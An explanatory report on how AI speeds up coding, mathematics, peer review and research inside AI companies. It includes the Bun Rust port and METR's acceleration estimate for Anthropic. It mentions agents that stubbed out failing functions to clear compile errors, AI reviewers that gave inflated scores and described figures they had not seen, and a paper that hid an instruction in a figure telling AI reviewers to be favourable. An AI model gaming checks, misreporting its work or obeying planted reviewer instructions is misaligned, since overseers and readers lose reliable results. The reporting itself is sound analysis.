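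The average effect across all programmers may be much smaller than the effect on adopters. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained software to recognise AI-written Python code in 30 million commits. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States and has raised programmers' quarterly output by 3.6%.

DORA, a Google research programme, surveys software professionals about how quickly their teams deliver changes and how often those changes cause problems. Its 2025 report linked AI use to faster delivery but also to greater instability, meaning more releases that fail or need urgent repairs. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers undid, but teams often repair a fault with a new change instead. DORA's finding is a correlation from survey answers, so it can't establish that AI caused the instability.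 It does suggest that teams should count repairs as well as releases when they measure their speed.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Some software projects have sped up far more than these averages. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. It was written in 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers have to manage memory by hand, and mistakes kept causing crashes and memory leaks. The language Rust prevents many of these mistakes automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used Claude to translate the whole program in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has a conflict of interest, but the code and its history are public.

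He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and had it write a guide. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448, with up to 64 working at once. One agent wrote each piece and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. The code did not compile at first, and the agents used the roughly 16,000 error messages as a list of what to fix. They then worked through Bun's tests until every one passed. At list prices, using the model would have cost about $165,000.

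Several conditions made such a large gain possible:

- The old program defined exactly what the new one should do, so nobody had to decide on features.
- The test suite didn't depend on the programming language. It made more than a million checks, and agents could run it as often as they liked.
- The work split into files and error messages that many agents could handle in parallel.
- One engineer who knew the program thoroughly watched the process and could decide to merge the result.

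Agents still needed correction. Early on, they interfered with each other's files. Later, when functions wouldn't compile, some agents replaced them with empty stand-ins, which removed the errors but left the code incomplete. Sumner usually corrected the instructions that had produced the bad code instead of repairing the code himself.

The new version had about a million lines. A person reading 500 lines an hour would have needed around 2,000 hours, or a working year, to review it all. Sumner read a good deal of the code, but relied mainly on the tests and the reviewing agents. Relying on them would be much riskier for a program with few tests or for new features, where somebody has to judge whether the software does what users want.

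The tests didn't catch everything. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked before the translation and broke after it. The team has fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a safety check in the old code also updated a list. Rust leaves such checks out of finished versions, so the list stopped updating for users even though it had worked during development.

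The new code also took longer than 11 days to reach users. Sumner merged it on 14 May 2026. Claude Code, which runs on Bun, included it from 17 June, 45 days after the port began. On 19 July, Willison (2026) found that Bun's latest official release was still the Zig version, although people could download a preview of the Rust version. Version 1.4, the first official release in Rust, came later.

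If the team had needed the same period after merging a version written by hand, the speedups would be:

Translation: 365 / 11 = 33

Start to use in Claude Code: (365 + 34) / 45 = 8.9

Start to official release: at most (365 + 66) / 77 = 5.6

The last figure may slightly overstate how long the port took to release, because the many new features in Bun 1.4 may also have delayed it. Even so, the team spent far longer on the steps after the merge than on the translation. The comparison also assumes that the company would otherwise have paid for a year of work, but Sumner says it would instead have kept fixing the bugs one at a time.

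### Finding flaws and patching them

Security work has a similar imbalance between finding problems and getting fixes to users. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source groups access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software. A model that can search large amounts of code quickly makes finding flaws less of a bottleneck, but somebody still has to confirm that each flaw is real, write a patch, check that it doesn't break anything else and release it. Then every organisation that runs the software has to install the new version.

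Suppose finding a flaw takes 20 days, confirming and patching it takes 10, and getting the patch installed takes another 30. If AI cuts the search to one day, the total falls from 60 days to 41, a speedup of about 1.5. If agents also cut confirmation and patching to two days, the total falls to 33 days, 30 of them spent on installation, and an even faster search would save at most one more day.

Many of the open-source programs that companies depend on have only a few volunteer maintainers. If agents send them more reports than they can check, a serious flaw may also wait behind dozens of minor or false ones. Agents can help by including a test that reproduces the flaw and a proposed patch with each report. Bun's team, for example, runs software that feeds the program unusual inputs around the clock. Claude turns the failures into tests and proposed fixes, and people review them. This had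 produced about 15 pull requests when Sumner wrote about it, few enough for a small team to review easily.

Slow installation also becomes more dangerous as models improve. Once a patch is public, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, and AI can speed up that comparison. A company that takes a month to install updates may have been reasonably safe when attackers needed weeks to build an attack. If attackers need only a day, the company is exposed for most of the month.

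## Publishing, checking and reusing results

A finding can speed up other work only once other people or agents can read it and have some reason to trust it. The agents in Anthropic's weak-teacher project could read each other's findings and had reason to trust them, because they had a shared forum and a server that scored every method. Most research has no such server. A scientist sends a paper to a journal, an editor finds referees, and the referees read it between their other duties and usually ask for changes. This often takes months. For major results in mathematics it can take years, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

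Many researchers post their work as a preprint before peer review, and others use it right away. Peer review therefore delays new work less than its length suggests, but readers of a preprint have to decide for themselves whether to believe it. Mathematics is the clearest case of how AI could change this, because software can check a proof.

### Proofs that agents can reuse

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. The author states a theorem and writes a proof, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms or from theorems it has already checked. An author who leaves a gap for later has to mark it with the word "sorry", so gaps are easy to find.

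Once Lean has checked a theorem's proof, anyone can use the theorem in another proof without rereading the first one. An agent can split a hard theorem into several smaller ones for other agents to prove in parallel. Lean checks each proof before the first agent combines them, so none of the agents has to trust the others. Reservoir, a public index of Lean projects, lists a small project called Unsorry that works in a similar way. By June 2026 it had proved five results that were missing from mathlib, the main shared library of Lean mathematics, and its later proofs could reuse earlier ones.

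Human reviewers hold mathlib contributions to a high standard, which takes time. Lean Pool, another project on Reservoir, accepts proofs that fall outside mathlib's scope. It uses automatic checks and a language model instead of human reviewers, and already holds about 900,000 lines of Lean from 129 projects. Lean still checks every proof, so the main risk is a badly chosen definition that later work has to build on.

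### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. At one week per manuscript, one specialist would need about 15 working years to check the collection.

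A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error broke an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from correcting an outdated citation to repairing proofs, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but hardly anyone had had time to read the papers.

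About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Somebody has to check the rest by reading the arguments. OpenAI had misjudged such an argument before, when it tried First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, in February 2026. It at first thought that one of its solutions was probably correct, but changed its mind after outside analysis, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).

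### What a Lean proof guarantees

A Lean proof guarantees that the theorem, as written in Lean, follows from the axioms. But the Lean version may differ from the paper's claim, and the paper's own proof may still be wrong.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked ChatGPT to translate a wrong proof of a true theorem into Lean. The theorem states that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result even though the proof ChatGPT had been given was wrong.

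They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. But one estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five, which makes it weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean version give different bounds and argue for them differently.

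Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch between the paper and the Lean code matters most for reuse, because a mathematician who borrows an intermediate step from the paper can't assume that Lean has checked it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their result is about the worst case, so people can still compare a particular paper with its Lean version.

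The most important check is whether the theorem in Lean matches the original question. A developer writing as gasstationmanager (2026) recommends in *Updates* keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and using software to confirm that the finished proof matches them. People then have to read only the statements and the definitions they depend on, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

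A committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI did this kind of check on the company's next big claim, a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the basis of much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. OpenAI announced the proof on 26 October. By 10 November, about two weeks later, the physicists were satisfied that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the written proof, which runs to 1,147 pages and was still unpublished, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Nobody knows how long it will take to understand it.

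Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing solutions that the maintainer of the problem list had missed.

### What mathematicians have made of the results

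Human checking of the 722 manuscripts has been slow and uneven. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 in his area, thought seven were relevant and found only one with a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to the same article, he also wants OpenAI to publish the list of problems the model failed to solve. That would help people judge how reliable the model is and which problems are still hard.

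Experts disagree about the writing. One called some of the texts AI slop, while another noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than earlier papers did. Bad writing takes up more of specialists' time when there are hundreds of papers, because they may have to reconstruct an argument before checking it.

The Unique Games Conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Its proof has a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the day after the release that almost nobody had understood it or any of the other proofs. Computer scientists can already use the conjecture as a fact, provided the Lean statement expresses it correctly, but they or their agents have to understand the proof's method before they can use it on other problems.

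Even a rumour of a result can change when other researchers publish. Three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone because they had heard an AI proof of Unique Games was coming, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026).

According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the mathematicians who advise OpenAI on such releases want companies to put results in scientific repositories, add Lean proofs, explain how they selected the problems and pay experts to analyse the output. Companies may not find enough experts, though, even if they pay. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics, which reportedly has 752 members, has asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

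### Can AI review the papers?

Other fields have nothing like Lean, and their reviewers were already busy. NeurIPS received 21,575 papers for its main track in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020. In October 2025, arXiv, the largest preprint archive in computer science, stopped accepting review articles and position papers in that field unless they had already passed peer review. It said language models had made such papers quick to write.

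If AI could review papers reliably, it could absorb much of this growth, but at the moment the verdict depends heavily on which model is used. Torres summarises *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, a preprint from October 2026 in which four language models reviewed 200 papers already published in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the papers, and another did so for all of them. A harsh verdict on a published paper may be right, but a model that gives one to every paper can't help an editor choose between papers.

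The experimenters also planted a flaw in each paper. AI reviewers found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws, depending on the model. In another test, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), AI reviewers overlooked errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been shown. Reviewers also need to see the code and logs, since they found many of the false results in the 117 agent-written papers only when they had that access.

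AI review scores can help predict which papers top journals will publish. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an older model, on finance papers from two series of meetings in 2024. Papers that scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to be published in one of the top three finance journals within two years. The model's ratings of correctness and clarity accounted for this, while its ratings of originality and significance did not improve the prediction. An editor might therefore use a model to spot weak papers early, but would still need people to judge which sound papers are important.

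Authors can exploit AI reviewers as well. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a paper with a hidden instruction telling any AI reviewer to be favourable, written inside a figure in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. The publisher retracted the paper. AI-written papers may get favourable reviews even without hidden instructions. In the simulations of *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers preferred them, but human judges did not share that preference.

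The most encouraging trial kept people in charge of the reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) reports a randomised study at ICLR, another large AI conference, in which a system sent private feedback on more than 20,000 reviews, pointing out vague comments, misunderstandings and rude remarks. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, adding about 80 words on average. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. The feedback made reviews better but probably no faster, since the reviewers did extra work.

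### False references

Checks are already failing at tasks as simple as confirming that a cited paper exists. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues used AI to help audit nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 cited a paper that didn't exist. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch. The rate increased about tenfold overall, although more than 99% of papers had no such reference.

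Publishers have responded with investigations and retractions, which are slow. In May, an education journal published an editorial by its own editors in which at least nine of the 31 references were false or had the wrong journal or authors. The publisher retracted it on 12 November. Software could have looked up all 31 references in minutes, so journals could stop most false references before publication.

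### When early sharing saves time

Suppose checking a result takes 30 days, and another team wants to build on it. If the team starts at once while somebody else checks the result, it finishes 30 days earlier than if it had waited, provided the result is right. If the result is wrong, the team has wasted 30 days of work but is no further behind than if it had waited. With a 10% chance of error, starting at once saves an average of 27 days and wastes an average of 3 days of work. Sharing the result early is worthwhile here because the check happens soon and the team hears about the outcome.

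Errors accumulate when nobody checks results. If ten results each depend on the one before, and each step has a 5% chance of adding an error, the chance that all ten are sound is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Agents can produce such a chain in days, and people who use the final result may then spend months finding the faulty step.

An error also does more harm when more people rely on the result. OpenAI found its sign error within a day, when only two other manuscripts in the collection depended on it. A study published in May 2025 that claimed large benefits from ChatGPT for students was cited hundreds of times before the publisher retracted it, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. If 20 teams each spend three months on a false result, they lose five years of work in total.

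A good record makes such errors easier to repair. Lean can list every theorem that uses a faulty definition, so people know what to fix. OpenAI's repository publishes corrections as new versions and keeps the old ones public. With ordinary papers, people can trace an error only through citations, and language models may make that harder. Torres notes that the models that favoured popular papers when they filled in missing citations also cited earlier work less critically than the human authors had. They also cited more people outside the authors' own circle, which could help findings spread between groups. But readers who meet a doubtful finding through an uncritical citation get no warning before they build on it.

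## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

An AI company does nearly all of its research on computers, so agents can take part in every step from the first idea to the trained model. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on their own work, and most of these figures count what agents and researchers do. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, goes further and estimates how much faster the company's models are improving.

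### Agent hours and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organisation had used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent runtime, so this comes to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Many of those hours overlap, because researchers run several agents at once and the agents launch their own helpers. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people had worked.

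An hour of runtime can be worth far more or far less than an hour of a person's work. An agent might take ten minutes to fix a bug that would take a person two hours, or spend all night on an idea that fails. If ten agents try the same fix and one succeeds, the total includes the hours of all ten. The average also doesn't show how widely use varied between researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of model time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the top tenth used more than $7,000.

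Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, even though OpenAI had paused some training for safety reasons that summer. But the company's computing power had also grown. If a team gets three times as many chips and runs twice as many experiments, the chips alone could explain the increase.

People still steer much of the work. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, which could be a one-line clarification or a rescue. If a researcher steps in twice for 15 minutes each and then spends half an hour checking the result of a six-hour task, she saves five hours of her own time. But the agent may sit idle until she notices it is stuck, so the task may not finish as early as her saved hours suggest. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left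 out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the figures describe the clearer cases.

Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed. Attendance has declined, and one team has stopped holding them. This informal observation may be better evidence of shorter cycle times than counts of code or experiments, which don't capture the time a researcher saves by getting an answer from an agent within minutes instead of waiting for a colleague.

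### Code and self-estimates at Anthropic

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. Code per engineer rose eightfold, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The two figures together suggest that Claude mostly adds to what people used to produce. If people still wrote 10% to 20% of eight times as much code, they would be writing 0.8 to 1.6 times as much as before. Across that range, most of Claude's code is work that nobody did in 2024, and its value is harder to judge than that of the human-written code Claude replaced.

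In March, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most "Cadillac tasks". Anthropic still thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Staff reported a twelvefold gain in October's informal polls, double the gain reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The March survey and the later polls may have reached different people, so we can't conclude from them that uplift tripled in seven months.

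In Anthropic's test of research decisions, where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, the Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's next step to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025. Where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' step only about 20% of the time. If researchers take a wrong turn at one decision in ten, a team that always followed the model would get a better next step at 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%, or about 24% of decisions. Researchers would have to take a wrong turn at more than two thirds of their decisions for the model's step to be better most of the time.

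### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic's automation index is meant to measure how much of the company's research and development Claude does. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 to AL5. Anthropic describes Claude as "leading" the work at AL4, where Claude does most of a task while a person supervises. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

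Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 matters most. If half of the work is really at AL3 and Claude rates a fifth of that work one level too high, a true share of 16% would appear as 26%. The low figure for February shows that Claude doesn't rate everything highly, but there may have been less AL3 work to overrate then. People could test for this bias by rating a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

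Even if the 26% figure is correct, it is weak evidence about speed. If that work had taken up 26% of researchers' time and now took none, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35. Any larger speedup would have to come from the other tasks, where Claude helps but a person stays in charge.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study so far. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

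METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon stop it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's summary of the data it received, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and efficiency, headcount, code output, spending on agents, and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 people. The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR met its team often, collected data and did some of the analysis.

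Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive, and some topics could not be discussed in interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. METR therefore relied partly on figures compiled by Anthropic's own staff.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

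Acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

By this estimate, the models now improve 1.9 times as fast as they used to (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the past year brought nearly two years of progress at the old rate.

METR's estimate depends on unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae explains that the estimate is higher than the acceleration of 1.7 reported in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes these newer models.

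With only a year of data, it is hard to tell a lasting increase in speed from a single jump. Suppose the old rate was 10 points a year, and one unusually good model added another 9 points without changing the rate. The total for the year would still be 19, but next year's would fall back to 10. thezvi notes that the released models alone could fit a jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but argues that the newer internal models rule this out. Those models do make it less likely, but a few models over a few months are too little evidence to show how long the faster rate will last.

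The confidence interval also doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of method. METR's other analyses of the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for this lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier numbers may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the comparison among its own models may be the better guide.

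Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true figure could well be closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, whose answers a benchmark can score. Progress on work that calls for taste or judgment may have been slower.

### How METR attributes the gain to AI

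METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used for training runs, did not cause the acceleration. Steady growth in compute, such as tripling every year, adds about the same amount to progress each year. Compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up, and METR found that it had not.

That leaves other causes, including more staff and better methods that people found without AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. The interviews support a large effect from AI, but staff told METR it came mainly from AI assisting people, not from agents working alone. Claude leads 26% of the work, which is compatible with this because AL4 tasks still have a human supervisor and may not be the ones that matter most.

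The estimate could be wrong in either direction, according to the summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation. It could be too high if METR underweighted other causes, if Anthropic's earlier growth was unusually slow, or if the benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check. It could be too low because some growth rates have recently risen further and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

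### The evidence Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report before publication. METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings relied on it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so that confidential information would not speed up other AI developers.

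Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them by saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He writes that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promises Anthropic's analysis "in the coming weeks".

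Readers can therefore see the main benchmark result but have to trust METR on much of the rest, including its analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it isn't confident because its view changed several times as more data arrived.

thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also says that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to fit it together.

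METR's staff had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research brings diminishing returns and depends on ever more computing power. After seeing the internal data, most of those on the project came to believe that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, although they still disagree among themselves. Their conclusion is more credible because they did not expect it, but others still need access to the data to check it.

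### Has AI doubled Anthropic's pace?

Anthropic treats a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, caused by AI, as a warning threshold. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI had sped up progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall factor was above 2. METR used one of the leading indicators in the private report to calculate that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

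METR has the stronger argument. The data are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a reader told only that the factor is below 2 might imagine 1.2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

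The threshold concerns the acceleration that AI causes, while METR's 1.9 includes every cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, its contribution is

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

If AI's share stayed the same, AI alone would account for a doubling once the total acceleration reached 2.25, since 1 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 2. That figure is well inside METR's confidence interval. Anthropic's researchers also used some AI during METR's baseline period, so the acceleration would be somewhat higher if measured against research done without AI. AI alone could therefore have already doubled Anthropic's pace by October, though the central estimate is below that. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing the risks of its models.

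METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, when it found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the report's survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the way Anthropic framed the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the report relied on internal tests and monitoring that the public couldn't see.

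METR's most important objection in May was that the argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before AI could fully automate it. METR's November findings describe such a case, in which people are still in charge and progress is about twice as fast as before. A company that watches only for agents able to replace its researchers could miss this kind of acceleration.

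### From eight times the code to twice the progress

The formulas for researcher uplift and overall research speedup show how code could increase eightfold while progress doubles. The table starts with Anthropic's figure for code and adds one assumption at a time. The second row is Kwa's estimate, which others at METR dispute, and the next two use Redwood Research's assumptions.

| Measure | Added assumption | Multiple |
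|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | None | 8 |
| Researcher uplift | Coding took half of researchers' time, and AI helps with nothing else | 2.8 |
| Overall research speedup | Computing power stays fixed, and the labour exponent is 0.55 | 1.8 |
| Rate at which models improve | A third of progress comes from larger training runs | 1.5 |

The last row is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1.77), or about 1.5, a little below the 1.72 that METR's figures imply for AI's contribution. The difference isn't surprising, since AI helps with more than coding and the models improved between the second quarter and October.

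By the same formula, the fourfold gain that staff reported in March implies an improvement rate of about 1.8, and the twelvefold gain from October implies 2.9. The October rate is above METR's confidence interval, which suggests that staff overestimated their gains. But some of the effect may not have appeared yet, because a finished model reflects research from months earlier.

These calculations are sensitive to the labour exponent. With an exponent of 0.55, an AI contribution of 1.72 would require a researcher uplift of about 3.8. With 0.7 it would require 2.8, and with 0.3 about 11, almost as much as staff reported in October. A large gain for each person can therefore mean only a modest gain for the company if computing power matters much more than labour.

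Some of the code also does nothing to improve the next model. In April, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes made the service more reliable for customers but probably did little to make the next Claude more capable.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become a constraint on work at Anthropic. The company has added an automated reviewer that checks each change before it is merged. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website, which engineers had missed. People still need to look for the bugs it doesn't catch.

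Faster coding also doesn't improve the ideas that researchers test. A comment on Kwa's analysis describes a team that can test more product ideas at lower cost but finds good ones about as often as before. If one idea in 20 works, testing 40 a month instead of 20 doubles the number of successes. But if the team tests its best ideas first, the second 20 will probably contain fewer good ones, so the gain will be smaller.

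Line counts can miss valuable work, too. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a brief description of the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The same work would normally have taken two to three days. The fix may have changed only one setting, but every researcher whose jobs kept crashing needed it.

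## Computing power, and whether faster AI research compounds

When Claude fixed the crashing training jobs at Anthropic, researchers could run their experiments again, but each experiment still took as long as before. Most experiments in AI research are training runs, which occupy chips from start to finish. Suppose a team has 1,000 GPUs and a typical experiment needs 100 of them for five days. The team can finish two experiments a day on average, so if agents write the code for twenty a day, eighteen have to wait.

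The team can instead run experiments a hundredth of the size, and the same GPUs finish 200 a day. AI companies already work this way, but small runs don't always predict large ones. A researcher quoted in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) says that training a model on human ratings of its answers works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-2. A team that tested the idea only on small models might have dropped it.

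Better algorithms may generally help more when training runs are larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that they make the main stage of training about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. They illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more unless T also increases. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have the compute for them. Agents with a fixed number of chips could look for methods that suit small runs.

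Even an improvement that works at every size usually doesn't make a leading model better until the next large training run is complete, which can take weeks or months. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, added this delay to its forecasting model in 2026, which lowered the forecast probability of very fast acceleration.

### The supply of chips

The total computing power of the world's AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown faster, by four to five times a year since 2010, though there is little data after 2024. If a company's computing power grows 3.3-fold in a year and its largest model needs 4.5 times as much as before, the company can run 27% fewer full-sized experiments than the year before (3.3 / 4.5 = 0.73). It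 can still run 3.3 times as many experiments of any fixed size.

Most research computing already goes to experiments. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Agents also need chips, and a chip that is running an agent isn't available for an experiment. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, though that share may have started out tiny.

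Building more computing capacity takes factories, memory chips, land, permits and a connection to the electricity grid. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and developers have cancelled projects worth $85 billion over three years. That is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars of investment AI developers have announced, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*. They consider it plausible that shortages of energy or data will slow AI progress by 2030, but also plausible that progress will accelerate dramatically.

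Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that computing power may be getting more expensive, which would be another sign of scarcity. Prices would rise if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips, but they would also rise if customer demand grew, so higher prices alone are weak evidence that algorithms are improving quickly.

### Can researchers replace chips?

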